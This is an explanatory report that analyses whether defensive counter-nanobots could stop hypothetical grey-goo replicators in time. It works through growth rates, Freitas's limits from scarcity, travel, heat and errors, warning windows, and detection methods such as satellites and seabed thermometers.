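# Whether counter-nanobots could stop self-replicating nanobots in time

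## The claim, the machines and the stages of the race

Grey goo is a hypothetical disaster in which self-replicating nanobots build copies of themselves from living matter and multiply until they have consumed the biosphere. Each nanobot would be a robot about the size of the smallest bacteria, with a simple onboard computer, arms that place atoms and molecules one at a time, and the ability to feed on whatever it lands on. It would copy itself without anyone supplying parts or power. In this report, a replicator is an attacking machine of this kind, and a counter-nanobot is a machine built to find and disable replicators, whether or not it can copy itself.

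Living things would be the natural target because they contain both building material and fuel. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first quantitative study of the scenario and assumed machines built largely of diamond-like carbon. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of living matter by weight but only about 0.03 per cent of crustal rock, and rock holds far too little usable energy to run a nanobot. Freitas proposed "global ecophagy", from the Greek for eating, as a more exact name for grey goo.

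### Where the fear came from

The idea of a machine that copies itself is older than nanotechnology. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s and 1950s that such a machine was possible in principle. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" whose offspring would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. Dyson expected people to stay in control of it, but warned that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

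The engineer K. Eric Drexler applied the idea to molecular-scale machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which gave grey goo two paragraphs and a note. Drexler wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like blowing pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". They need not be grey or gooey. He chose the name to stress that something could out-compete all life on Earth and still be less interesting than a species of crabgrass. He also wrote that such replicators could easily be too tough, small and fast-spreading to stop, "at least if we make no preparation".

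*Omni* magazine introduced the phrase to a mass audience later that year. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, revived the fear in a widely read *Wired* essay, and Freitas wrote his study in response to the debate that followed.

### What exists today

Neither replicators nor counter-nanobots exist. According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, a reference article on a nanotechnology website, nobody has built a machine remotely capable of copying itself in the open environment, and no current research roadmap includes one. The nanorobots that researchers build draw power from magnetic fields, light, ultrasound or chemical fuels, and are usually steered from outside in confined settings. They cannot collect raw materials or reproduce. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) notes that the decades since Drexler proposed his mechanical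 designs have brought "little success" in producing working examples. Living cells are the working self-replicating machines of roughly this size.

Scientists also disagree about whether replicators could ever work. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that a molecular machine's arms would be made of atoms, and so would be too thick and sticky to place single reactive atoms precisely. Drexler disputed this, but came to think replicators pointless, arguing in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that manufacturing systems that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. In a later comment on a journal's website, Drexler described the grey goo scenarios as popular fantasies that had grown out of ideas obsolete within a few years of the book's publication.

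That removes the commercial reason for building a free-living replicator, and with it much of the risk of an accident. Freitas also thought replicators able to eat the biosphere were so hard to design that they were highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. But a person who wants to do harm has a different motive, and Freitas and Merkle had "lawbreakers or rogue states" in mind when they turned from safe design to defence. The question about counter-nanobots is therefore whether they could stop replicators if somebody did build and release them.

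### Active shields and blue goo

To prepare, Drexler proposed an active shield, a standing defence that would watch for dangerous replicators and destroy them, much as an immune system deals with germs. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1997), a philosopher, pointed out that a shield built like a wall would be vulnerable, because blowing a hole in it might be much easier than rebuilding it, and the replicators could then devastate an unprotected interior. A shield modelled on the immune system would have to permeate everything it protects. Bostrom was somewhat hopeful because higher organisms survive among viruses and bacteria. Those germs evolved, whereas an enemy would design the replicators, but he added that designing the defence as well might cancel out that advantage.

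Active shields were soon nicknamed "blue goo". The earliest use cited in Word Spy's dictionary entry *blue goo* dates from 1989. The writer pictured a world "INFESTED" with defensive nanomachines at high density, ready to act at the first sign of trouble. A hostile machine could hide for as long as it liked, the writer reasoned, but it would eventually have to do some damage, which would give it away. The writer also saw that somebody might subvert the "nanopolice" or slip in a traitorous strain that out-replicated the loyal one. Nanotech Now's glossary adds that blue goo could easily make too much of itself and would be hard to clean up, even to make way for a later version. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, has a humorous entry, *blue goo*, in which the police nanobots also mend the ozone layer and prevent halitosis.

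### Two versions of the claim

A common reply to the grey goo fear is that every offensive technology has led to a defensive one, so counter-nanobots would appear and stop the replicators. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a form of this argument to the US Congress in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). He objected that writers such as Joy imagine future dangers released into today's unprepared world, whereas defensive technologies "will grow along with the dangers". His main evidence was that antivirus software had kept computer viruses to a nuisance, though people once feared they would destroy computer networks. Freitas and Merkle argued from biology that every defence against harmful living replicators has a mechanical counterpart that should work at least as well.

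The reply that counter-nanobots could stop self-replicating nanobots can mean two things. The weak version is that someone eventually invents a defence that works. The strong version is that enough counter-nanobots are working in the right places before the damage is irreversible. Only the strong version would save the biosphere, because the weak one allows the defence to come too late.

The historical record supports the weak version much better than the strong one. A company that lost files to a new computer virus could restore them from a backup and install the antivirus update a week later, so a late defence was good enough. Because those losses were recoverable, such cases cannot show that a defence will arrive before an irreversible loss. The strong version also gains little support from the fact that defences grow along with dangers, because a defence can advance at the same pace as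 a danger and still remain a year behind it.

Some people who expect a defence to succeed have treated the strong version as a requirement that somebody must meet. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil wrote that a nanotechnology immune system must be in place before grey goo scenarios become possible, and that it must catch even stealthy replication at very low concentrations. Freitas and Merkle also called advance planning "essential", after confidently comparing the defence with biology. On both views, a defence could still fail because nobody prepared it.

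### Why a short delay matters

How much a delay costs depends on how fast the replicators multiply. A population grows exponentially when each member produces new members at a steady rate, so that the increase in any minute is proportional to the number already present. The growth time, written τ, is the time in which an unchecked population grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Starting from N₀ replicators, the number after a time t is

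N(t) = N₀ e^(t/τ).

Setting N(t) equal to 2N₀ gives the doubling time, which is τ multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 τ.

*Engines of Creation* gives the example of a replicator that floats in a bottle of chemicals and builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. The two build two more in the next 1,000 seconds, and so on. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are more than 68 billion replicators. The doubling time is 1,000 seconds, so the growth time is about 1,440 seconds, or 24 minutes.

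Doubling time and growth time are easy to confuse, and the error compounds. Suppose a machine can make its own mass in 1,000 seconds. That is its doubling time if each copy starts work only once it is complete, which Freitas calls discrete replication and considers more practical, but its growth time if every finished part goes to work immediately. In the second case, ten hours yield about 4 × 10¹⁵ machines, some 60,000 times as many as discrete replication would. Freitas's estimate of roughly 100 seconds for a fast replicator is a growth time, equivalent to doubling every 69 seconds.

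The replicators in Drexler's bottle would run out of supplies long before their numbers became alarming. With unlimited supplies, he calculated, they would weigh a ton in less than a day. Suppose that ton of replicators were in a forest of a million tons, turning it into copies of themselves, ton for ton, at the same speed. Counter-nanobots that halted them at this point would save all but a millionth of the forest. Twenty doublings later, after about five and a half hours, the whole forest would be gone. A defence perfected after that could still prove the weak version of the claim right, but it would be too late to save any of the forest. For most of those hours the forest would not look doomed, since 99.9 per cent of it would still be standing less than three hours before the end.

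### What the defence has to do, and when

Besides counter-nanobots that work in a laboratory, a defence needs people to make enough of them, notice the attack and get the machines to the right places. The table lists the stages in order, assuming that the defenders store their counter-nanobots until an attack comes.

| Stage | When it runs | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Before release | Engineers design and test counter-nanobots, along with the sensors that will look for replicators |
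| Stocking | Before release | Factories build a reserve of counter-nanobots, or the capacity to make them quickly |
| Detection | After release | Sensors or people notice that replicators are at work |
| Identification | After release | The defenders establish what the replicators are and what will disable them |
| Production | After release | Factories make whatever the reserve lacks |
| Delivery | After release | Counter-nanobots reach the places where the replicators are |
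| Removal | After release | Counter-nanobots disable replicators faster than the survivors multiply |

A year spent designing counter-nanobots before the replicators are released costs money, but an hour spent on the same work after release gives the replicators time to double several times.

The warning window is the time between detection and the point at which nobody can stop the replicators or the damage becomes unacceptable. Late detection shortens it. The response time is the total time needed for identification, production and delivery, and it has to fit within the window. In the forest example, suppose sensors detect the replicators when they weigh one ton and the largest acceptable loss is a thousand tons. The warning window is then ten doublings, or about two hours and 47 minutes. If identification, production and delivery take only an hour each, the response time is three hours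 and the defence is too late.

Even counter-nanobots that arrive on time will fail at removal if they disable replicators more slowly than new ones appear, so how many arrive matters as much as when they arrive.

Defenders can shorten the response time by completing some stages before the replicators are released. A large enough reserve of finished counter-nanobots removes the need for emergency production, and spreading them through the environment in advance also does most of the delivery. The blue goo of 1989 was the extreme case, with defenders already everywhere and only detection, identification and removal left to do. Freitas has favoured nearly the opposite approach, in which defenders detect the replicators, quickly design an antidote and mass-produce it in factories. This avoids filling the world with police machines, but more of the work has to be done while the replicators multiply.

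Inventing the whole technology after release is harder to imagine, unless the replicators are very slow. Engineers would need to develop both counter-nanobots and the factories to make them within the warning window. If they have not developed both by the time somebody can build a replicator, the world enters what Bostrom later called a period of vulnerability, during which an attacker can choose when to release the replicators.

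## How fast replicators could multiply, and what would slow them

How much time the defenders have depends mainly on how quickly the replicators multiply. Nobody can measure this because no replicator exists, so Freitas estimated it from the size of the smallest plausible machine and the speed of its arms. He then worked out what would slow such machines down.

### From one replicator to the whole biosphere

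Freitas started with a manipulator arm that Drexler had designed on paper, which contains about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. Its tip moves at one centimetre a second over arcs of ten nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), which allows about a million placements a second. Freitas estimated that a replicator with two of these arms and a simple computer would need at least 70 million atoms, making it about as heavy as the smallest cells that can live independently. At that rate, one arm placing one atom at a time would take 70 seconds to place 70 million atoms, and Freitas put the growth time at roughly 100 seconds.

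Arms that moved a hundred times faster might cut the growth time to one second, though Freitas considered this "probably unachievable". The arms would run much hotter, and heat causes errors. Freitas gave the example of a tiny force sensor that would misread 0.2 per cent of the time at 300 kelvins (27 °C) and 16 per cent at 1,000 kelvins.

A replicator of 70 million atoms weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Freitas estimated the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Since about 23 per cent of that is carbon, he took 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg as the most that carbon-based replicators could ever weigh. The time to get from one replicator to that mass is

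t = τ ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 76 τ,

or 109 doublings. With a growth time of 100 seconds, this takes about two hours and seven minutes.

The size of the biosphere hardly affects how long it would last. One a thousand times larger would last less than 12 minutes (seven growth times) longer. The starting quantity matters more, because an attacker can choose it. An attacker who grew a kilogram of replicators in a sealed factory would have completed 41 of the 76 growth times before releasing them, and the remaining 35 would take 58 minutes.

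A large population of replicators takes as long to double as a small one. *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate*, a 2018 paper on how cells grow, explains why: twice as many machines have to build twice as many copies. Replicators can double sooner by building each copy faster or by starting the next copy before finishing the last. The doubling time therefore depends on the design and stays the same as the population grows, unless something in the environment interferes.

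### Scarce elements

A replicator cannot finish a copy until it has gathered enough of the scarcest ingredient. Freitas estimated the delay by dividing an element's share of the machine by its share of the surroundings. Published designs for diamond-like machine parts are 3.65 to 7.98 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body, which he used to represent living matter, is 0.197 per cent sulphur. Growth would therefore take 19 to 41 times as long. At the upper end, 100 seconds becomes 4,100 seconds, and the two hours become three and a half days. A shortage of iron similarly limits the growth of plankton in the open ocean.

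A careful designer could avoid much of this delay. One of the published parts is more than 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and Freitas expected a good choice of materials to reduce most of the other shortages. Scarcity is thus a brake on careless designs. (Machines that float in the air and live on carbon dioxide and sunlight are a special case, since they would eventually shade one another.)

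Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from a simpler replicator that fed on only one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyres or road asphalt. The world's asphalt weighs about 0.6 per cent as much as the biosphere. Such a machine would do far less damage than an omnivorous one, but its designer would not have to work out how to digest every living thing.

### Travel time

Replicators also have to reach their food. If they start from N evenly spaced sites and spread at speed v over a planet of radius R, Freitas's minimum time to cover it is

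t = (1/v) √(4πR²/N).

He took v as 10 metres a second, roughly the average wind speed and close to the fastest such a tiny machine could fly under its own power. The journey takes about 30 days from one site, three days from a hundred sites, six hours from ten thousand, and 40 minutes from a million. Because of the square root, an attacker needs a hundred times as many sites to cut the time to a tenth.

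Growth stops being exponential once the replicators in the middle of a patch run out of food, because only those near the edge can go on copying. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the area they have eaten grows with the square of the time. For fast replicators from a single accidental release, what would otherwise take two hours would take a month. The region around the release would get much less protection, because the wind could carry the replicators about 70 kilometres in the first two hours.

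Travel time would also do little to slow a well-equipped attacker. Freitas pointed out that aircraft could scatter seed replicators around the world, much as they scatter leaflets in wartime. With a million sites about 20 kilometres apart, travel would take less time than replication.

### Waste heat

Freitas considered heat a tighter limit. Replicators use energy to build copies, and that energy ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more. In Freitas's formula, a planet with a surface temperature of T kelvins can get rid of the replicators' heat at a rate of

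P = 2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts.

The first term is all the heat the Earth radiates, and the second is the heat it receives from the Sun. Freitas left out greenhouse gases, which would add to the warming. Without replicators, the two terms balance at 281 kelvins, or 8 °C.

At 300 kelvins, the planet can shed heat at a rate P of about 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. Drexler estimated that building carbon-rich products would waste about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram if the designers made no special effort to save energy. With a growth time of 100 seconds, each kilogram of replicators builds another kilogram in that time and so gives off a million watts. Fifty million tons of them, only 0.001 per cent of the mass of the biosphere, would produce heat at rate P.

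The replicators would then have to hold their total heat output constant to keep the temperature from rising further. This would limit them to building about 520,000 tons of copies a second, however many of them there were, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculated that the last doubling would take 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. The 16 before it would together take about as long, so the last 17 doublings would take about 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or seven months.

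Freitas's better-known figure of 20 months assumes that the replicators warm the Earth by only about 4 °C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring. At 285 kelvins, the planet can shed only about a fifth as much of their heat as in his hotter scenario, so the last doubling takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months. The 20-month figure covers only that doubling. If Freitas had included the earlier ones, as he did for the seven-month figure, the total would have been more than three years.

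Both figures are for replicators that multiply slowly enough to keep the planet cool. If they instead multiplied fast enough to heat it to 373 kelvins, the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days.

The seven-month estimate also looks too long on Freitas's own numbers. He assumed that the last doubling would produce 100 MJ of waste heat for every kilogram of the biosphere, or 5 × 10²³ joules. But he also estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, and replicators cannot give off more heat than their food contains. Sunlight does not make up the difference, because the formula already counts all of it as heat. At 300 kelvins the planet could shed 10²³ joules in about 22 days. The land alone, which holds nearly all the biomass, would take about ten weeks. Heat would still delay fast replicators considerably, but by weeks rather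 than most of a year.

The delay would also come late. Starting from one replicator with a growth time of 100 seconds, a population spread widely enough to stay cool would reach 50 million tons in an hour and 49 minutes. Global heating would begin to slow it only then, when defenders would already face about 3 × 10²⁸ replicators. A crowded patch would overheat sooner, since the still air around leaves and grass insulates well.

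### Could efficient replicators escape the heat limit?

Soon after the study appeared, the programmer Hal Finney praised its numbers but disputed its reassuring conclusion in a mailing-list message, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He found the 20-month case absurd because it assumes that replicators could eat the biosphere while people noticed only the temperature. He also objected to the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram, which Drexler had meant for systems in which saving energy was not a priority. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would make saving energy a priority. Finney pointed out that at 10 MJ per kilogram, seven months shrinks to about three weeks.

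This objection is sound, and the true delay may be even shorter. If carbon limits the replicators to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, as Freitas assumed elsewhere, then building all of them at 10 MJ per kilogram would release heat that a planet at 300 kelvins could shed in less than three days. But Finney overstated the speed of the most efficient machines Drexler thought possible, at 0.1 MJ per kilogram, when he suggested they would finish in minutes. Freitas's formula gives nearly three hours for their last doubling at 300 kelvins. The 76 seconds that Finney quoted came from the one-second growth time, which doesn't account for heat.

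Freitas had expected the machines to be wasteful because he doubted that early nanotechnology would be much more efficient than enzymes, which evolution has been improving for billions of years, and because he thought a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would need especially complex chemistry. For comparison, he calculated that plants use 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Finney replied that this made the replicators less capable than a plant. The comparison is weak for either side, because sugar contains about 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon, which suggests that the 38 MJ is energy plants store rather than waste.

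Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the web version of the study, answered in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that efficient machines were possible but would take a very long time to develop. He added that they would also have to run more slowly than plants to be much more efficient. This makes physical sense, because moving parts generally waste less energy when they move slowly.

Bradbury did not say how much more slowly energy-saving replicators would grow, and the reply depends on this. If saving energy lengthened the growth time tenfold, to 1,000 seconds, the 76 growth times would still take only 21 hours. To restore a delay of seven months, the growth time would have to be about three days. That is plausible for something that grows more slowly than a plant, but nobody has shown that an efficient replicator must be so slow. The other half of the reply, that efficient machines would come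 late, helps only if the defenders use the extra years to prepare.

Very slow replicators would also have to outpace the regrowth of plants, which Freitas estimated would require removing between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year. A population that kept growing exponentially would eventually pass that threshold, so regrowth would only delay it.

### Would anyone build them, and would they work?

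Other critics think that Freitas and Finney both overestimated replicators. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which Drexler wrote with Chris Phoenix, argues that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. Drexler compared the factory they proposed to a desktop printer, which stays where somebody puts it. The factory could make the parts for a second one, so production could still grow exponentially, but neither factory could move around and consume a forest. According to Drexler, researchers had begun to abandon small self-replicating designs more than a decade earlier.

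Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, thought an accidental replicator very unlikely, as Freitas did. They suggested that manufacturing systems could check whether a requested product was a self-replicator. They called the whole scenario speculative and improbable.

These are good reasons to expect fewer attempts, but they would not slow a replicator once someone had built it. Drexler accepted that runaway replication would not violate physical law. Checks on what a factory makes would not stop an attacker who controlled the factory, and the attacker could use it to make the kilogram of replicators that shortens the race by more than half.

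A more basic objection is that the machines would not work. Smalley argued that their arms would be too thick and sticky. Critics have added that tiny parts tend to cling together without water between them, and that at room temperature they jitter too much to be positioned exactly. Some also argue that evolution has had billions of years to improve microscopic self-copying, so an artificial replicator would be unlikely to multiply faster than bacteria.

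The argument from evolution is suggestive but not decisive, because evolution moves in small steps that must each produce a working organism, and so may have missed designs that an engineer could reach. The mechanical objections apply best to dry, diamond-like machines and less well to other materials. Even a replicator that multiplied only as fast as bacteria would be dangerous if it could eat anything. The fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes, but only with the right food, temperature and acidity. At one doubling every 20 minutes, 109 doublings take about 36 hours.

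### Heat and errors in building

Freitas later raised a serious doubt about his own scenario. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, he wrote that mechanosynthesis, which builds molecules by pressing atoms into place, appeared extremely reliable for diamond at about 80 kelvins (−193 °C), but that at room temperature competing reactions might put atoms in the wrong places. A large factory could keep its most delicate steps in a refrigerated chamber and check for faults, but a microscopic replicator would have no room for spare production lines or for checking every step, so a single error could ruin the copy.

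Copying a replicator could take so many steps that even rare errors would slow its growth. Suppose that a replicator places 70 million atoms one at a time and that any mistake spoils the copy. With one error in every 100 million placements, about half the copies would work. With one in every 10 million, only about one in 1,100 would. If the machine had to finish each copy before discovering the fault, the average time to make a working copy would then rise from 100 seconds to more than a day. If it wore out before succeeding, it would make no working copies.

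The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced an effort to fund a proper study and described Freitas's evidence as preliminary. The idea therefore remains a possible obstacle, and it applies only to replicators that build with diamond-like materials at ambient temperature.

### What laboratories have achieved

Recent experiments show how far mechanosynthesis has to go. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon. The team, which includes Freitas and Merkle, works at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. It used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, at 4 kelvins. Molecules standing on one surface each hold a pair of carbon atoms. The operators bring a silicon chip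 up to one of these molecules until the carbon bonds to the chip, then pull the chip away. They use a fresh molecule for each pair.

The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. The researchers also joined pairs into four-atom chains. In a sequence of four transfers that produced two chains side by side, each step succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the sequence. Even at 97 per cent per step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed only about one time in 20.

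In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) showed that better tools can be much more reliable. On bare silicon, their first tool deposited carbon in only 54 per cent of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. After they replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, it removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvins and all 100 at 77 kelvins. That fits Freitas's expectation that cold mechanosynthesis can be reliable, although removing silicon is a different task from building diamond. A hundred successes in a row are also too few to tell whether the error rate is one in a thousand or one in 100 million.

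Neither experiment involved self-copying, so there is no growth time to report. The microscope is vastly larger than anything it builds, and chemists have to make the tool molecules separately.

DNA has come closer. *DNA origami* (2021), a review of methods for folding DNA into shapes, cites a 2017 experiment by He and colleagues in which self-replicating "rafts" of folded DNA multiplied exponentially. The experimenters supplied the DNA and applied cycles of temperature changes and ultraviolet light, and the rafts doubled with each cycle. Because the laboratory's schedule set the pace, the experiment gives little evidence of how fast a free-living machine could copy itself.

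### Growth times for comparison

The bacterial row in the table is the most reliable because it is based on measurements. The 100-second row is a theoretical extreme that assumes the hardest engineering problems have been solved. The one-day row represents a machine severely slowed by errors or energy-saving. The last column gives the length of 76 growth times, assuming no delay from travel or heat.

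| Type of replicator | Growth time, τ | Doubling time | 76 growth times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's minimal replicator | 100 seconds | 69 seconds | 2.1 hours |
| Machine that builds its own mass in 1,000 seconds, with each part starting work at once | 1,000 seconds | 11.6 minutes | 21 hours |
| Replicator as fast as a fast-growing bacterium | 1,730 seconds | 20 minutes | 1.5 days |
| Freitas's minimal replicator with a severe sulphur shortage | 4,100 seconds | 47 minutes | 3.6 days |
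| Slow replicator | 1 day | 16.6 hours | 76 days |

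## How much warning detection would give

The length of the warning window, W, depends on how many replicators there are at its start and at its end. Call the number at detection N_d and the number at the limit, when the defence is too late, N_L. If the population grows exponentially throughout, then N_L = N_d e^(W/τ), and solving for W gives

W = τ ln(N_L / N_d).

The number of replicators released does not appear in the formula because releasing more makes detection and the limit come earlier by the same amount, as long as the release itself is too small to detect.

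The window lengthens in proportion to the growth time, but only logarithmically with sensor sensitivity. A tenfold improvement in sensitivity always adds ln 10, or about 2.3, growth times, which is less than four minutes if the growth time is 100 seconds. Defenders whose alarm goes off at 1 per cent of the limit would need one that goes off at 0.01 per cent to double the window with sensors alone.

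| Growth time, τ | Window if detected at 1% of the limit | At one millionth | At one hundred-millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 8 minutes | 23 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds | 1.3 hours | 3.8 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 2,750 seconds | 3.5 hours | 10.6 hours | 14.1 hours |
| 1 day | 4.6 days | 13.8 days | 18.4 days |

### Dust that blocks the sun

The 2,750-second row comes from the "gray dust" scenario, for which Freitas worked out the window in most detail. These replicators would float in the air and block sunlight, getting carbon from carbon dioxide, hydrogen from water vapour and energy from the sun. Freitas thought building a machine almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen would be very difficult but possible in theory.

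Small dust would multiply faster than large dust because it has more surface for collecting gas and light relative to its mass. A replicator with a radius of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) would need about 12,300 seconds to collect the carbon for a copy. A replicator a tenth as wide would need a tenth of the time, but ultraviolet light would soon destroy it unless it had a shield. Freitas estimated that a working core 59 nanometres in radius would need about 215 nanometres of graphite around it to last long enough to make 64 copies. With this shield, the machine would have a radius of about 275 nanometres and a growth time of about 2,750 seconds.

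Dust that started from one such machine would block 1 per cent of the sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days. Freitas took 1 per cent as the smallest change that existing instruments would detect, so the dust would multiply unnoticed for more than 44 hours. The time between detection and the loss of all sunlight would be 2,750 × ln 100, or about 12,700 seconds (3.5 hours).

Dust counters might detect it earlier. Freitas suggested that good enough ones could raise the alarm at less than one hundred-millionth of the final mass. At that level the window is 2,750 × ln 10⁸ seconds, or about 14 hours. Making the alarm a million times more sensitive would give the defenders about ten and a half more hours.

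Even that gain depends on recognising the replicators. When they had reached one hundred-millionth of their final mass, each cubic metre of air would contain about five of them. Monitors in the clean rooms of chip factories can measure dust that sparse, but quiet country air contains about 20 million particles per cubic metre, and air in a congested city centre contains 150 million. Replicators would double the count in country air only after reaching 4 per cent of their final number, and a light meter would have detected them by then. Freitas made the early alarm conditional on somebody developing "more highly discriminating monitors".

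The growth time could be wrong in either direction. Freitas's energy estimate assumes noon sunlight on a cloudless day, but half the dust would be in darkness at any moment, so real dust might take at least twice as long to double. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the same mailing-list discussion as Finney and Bradbury, objected that Freitas assumed a single broken chemical bond would destroy a replicator. A tougher design would need less shielding and could be smaller. Yudkowsky suggested trying a tolerance of 10,000 broken bonds or more. For 10,000, Freitas's formula gives a radius of about 170 nanometres and a growth time of about 1,700 seconds, which shortens the window from 3.5 hours to 2.2.

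### When the dust shades itself

Exponential growth stops once the dust blocks the sunlight, because any further replicators are in the shade of those above them. The Earth receives a fixed amount of sunlight, so the dust as a whole can build only a fixed amount of new dust each second. Freitas put this at about 140,000 tons. (The change would be less abrupt than Freitas's simple model implies. Specks scattered at random overlap, so dust with a combined cross-section equal to the Earth's surface would block only about 63 per cent of the light.)

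At that stage the dust would weigh about 370 million tons and contain about 0.04 per cent of the carbon in the air. Converting the rest would take another 72 days, or six hours without the shading.

Freitas concluded that counter-nanobots could quickly catch up during those 72 days, since a constant output is easier to overtake than an exponential one. But the damage would already have begun by then, and plants would be in the dark while the defenders worked. The slow growth would also be temporary, because as the defenders thinned the dust, the surviving replicators would get full sunlight again and go back to doubling every 32 minutes. Freitas proposed a planet-wide net for the clean-up, but Finney remarked that if the defenders missed any replicators, they would have to start again. By Freitas's figures, one survivor could darken the sky again in two days.

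### Looking for heat

Replicators that build copies quickly give off a lot of heat. Freitas therefore recommended continuous infrared surveillance by geostationary satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth, to look for sudden hot spots and track the amount of living matter. This is more practical than inspecting matter piece by piece, because a few satellites can cover the planet with existing technology and the people watching don't need to know what a replicator looks like.

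Bradbury argued that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots and that, with enough monitoring, people would know the day anyone released replicators. For a release at one site, this could save most of the planet, though perhaps not the surrounding region. Bradbury had in mind satellites that observed each place every few hours to few days, but a population with a growth time of 100 seconds multiplies by 4 × 10¹⁵ in an hour. If a satellite passed over hourly and somebody released one replicator just after a pass, there would be about seven grams of replicators by the next pass and 32 billion tons by the one after that, if nothing had slowed them. Continuous coverage would avoid the gap between passes.

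Finney described an attack in which heat would give much less warning. Someone could coat replicators in rock and release them as dust over many months, so that billions or trillions of patches later started growing at the same time. Each patch might be too small to stand out, so the warning would have to come from a rise in the Earth's average temperature. Finney calculated that the replicators would need only six or seven doublings to go from producing enough heat to warm the planet by 4 °C to producing enough to bring it to the boiling point of water. Without his rounding, the number is slightly over five. Either way, at a growth time of 100 seconds, this takes six or seven minutes.

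Air thermometers would react later still, because the air takes time to warm. Based on Freitas's figure for the atmosphere's heat capacity, a heat output that would eventually warm the planet by 4 °C would take more than three weeks to warm all the air by that much. The same lag would delay the boiling, but the replicators could keep eating in the meantime. Satellites that measure infrared radiation from the ground would detect the heat sooner, because the leaves and soil around the replicators would warm before the air.

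Bradbury replied that the replicators could not grow evenly. Deserts, polar regions and the oceans have too little food or energy, so the places richest in both would show up as hot spots. This would help defenders find the replicators but give them little extra time, because the replicators would grow fastest in the places with the most life.

Bradbury also suggested a worldwide network of briefcase-sized mass spectrometers, which identify substances by the masses of their molecules. They would sample air and water and report by satellite, much as networks of seismometers detect nuclear tests. Replicators that took living matter apart would probably release gases such as nitrogen oxides, and to go undetected, the attacker would have to keep these below natural variations. The network would therefore be useful for detecting replicators that limit their energy use to stay cool.

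Even a good alarm doesn't help if the response is too slow. Bradbury expected defences prepared in advance to take "days to weeks" to deploy. That fits easily within the 7 to 20 months he was discussing, but not within 14 hours. Even if the alarm went off at one hundred-millionth of the limit, a one-week response would be in time only if the growth time were at least nine hours.

### The temperature of the sea floor

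In the scenario Freitas named "gray plankton", replicators multiply at the bottom of the sea, where satellites would not detect them, before invading the land. Sediments on the continental margins contain 1–2 × 10¹⁶ kg of carbon in methane trapped in ice, roughly ten times as much carbon as all living things. Freitas proposed monitoring the temperature near the sea floor, where a change of 1 °C over 100 metres of depth would stand out because most of the ocean is close to 4 °C.

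To find out how many replicators would cause such a change, Freitas calculated that the temperature difference would conduct about 0.005 watts per square metre through still water, or 2 × 10¹² watts over the whole seabed. About 20,000 tons of replicators would give off this much heat if their growth time were 1,000 seconds. By then they would have used less than a billionth of the carbon in the ocean and its sediments, but they could use up the methane in about six hours.

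The detection threshold is far too optimistic. It assumes that the temperature difference already exists, but 2 × 10¹² watts would take more than a thousand years to produce it. Warming the bottom 100 metres of the ocean by an average of half a degree takes about 8 × 10²² joules. At 100 MJ of waste heat per kilogram, the replicators would release that much only after building 8 × 10¹⁴ kg of copies. Four or five more doublings, taking less than an hour, would then exhaust the methane. To give useful warning, thermometers would have to detect much smaller changes very close to the sea floor.

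### Sampling and cell-by-cell inspection

Defenders could also check samples of soil, water or leaves for replicators. This can find replicators that are too slow or too few to produce noticeable heat. It would work best against what Freitas called "gray lichens", which would build themselves from elements common in rock and live on sunlight. Even if they spread ideally, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere. Topsoil contains tens of trillions of microbes per cubic metre, but Freitas expected machines made of minerals to be easy to tell from both microbes and grains of rock.

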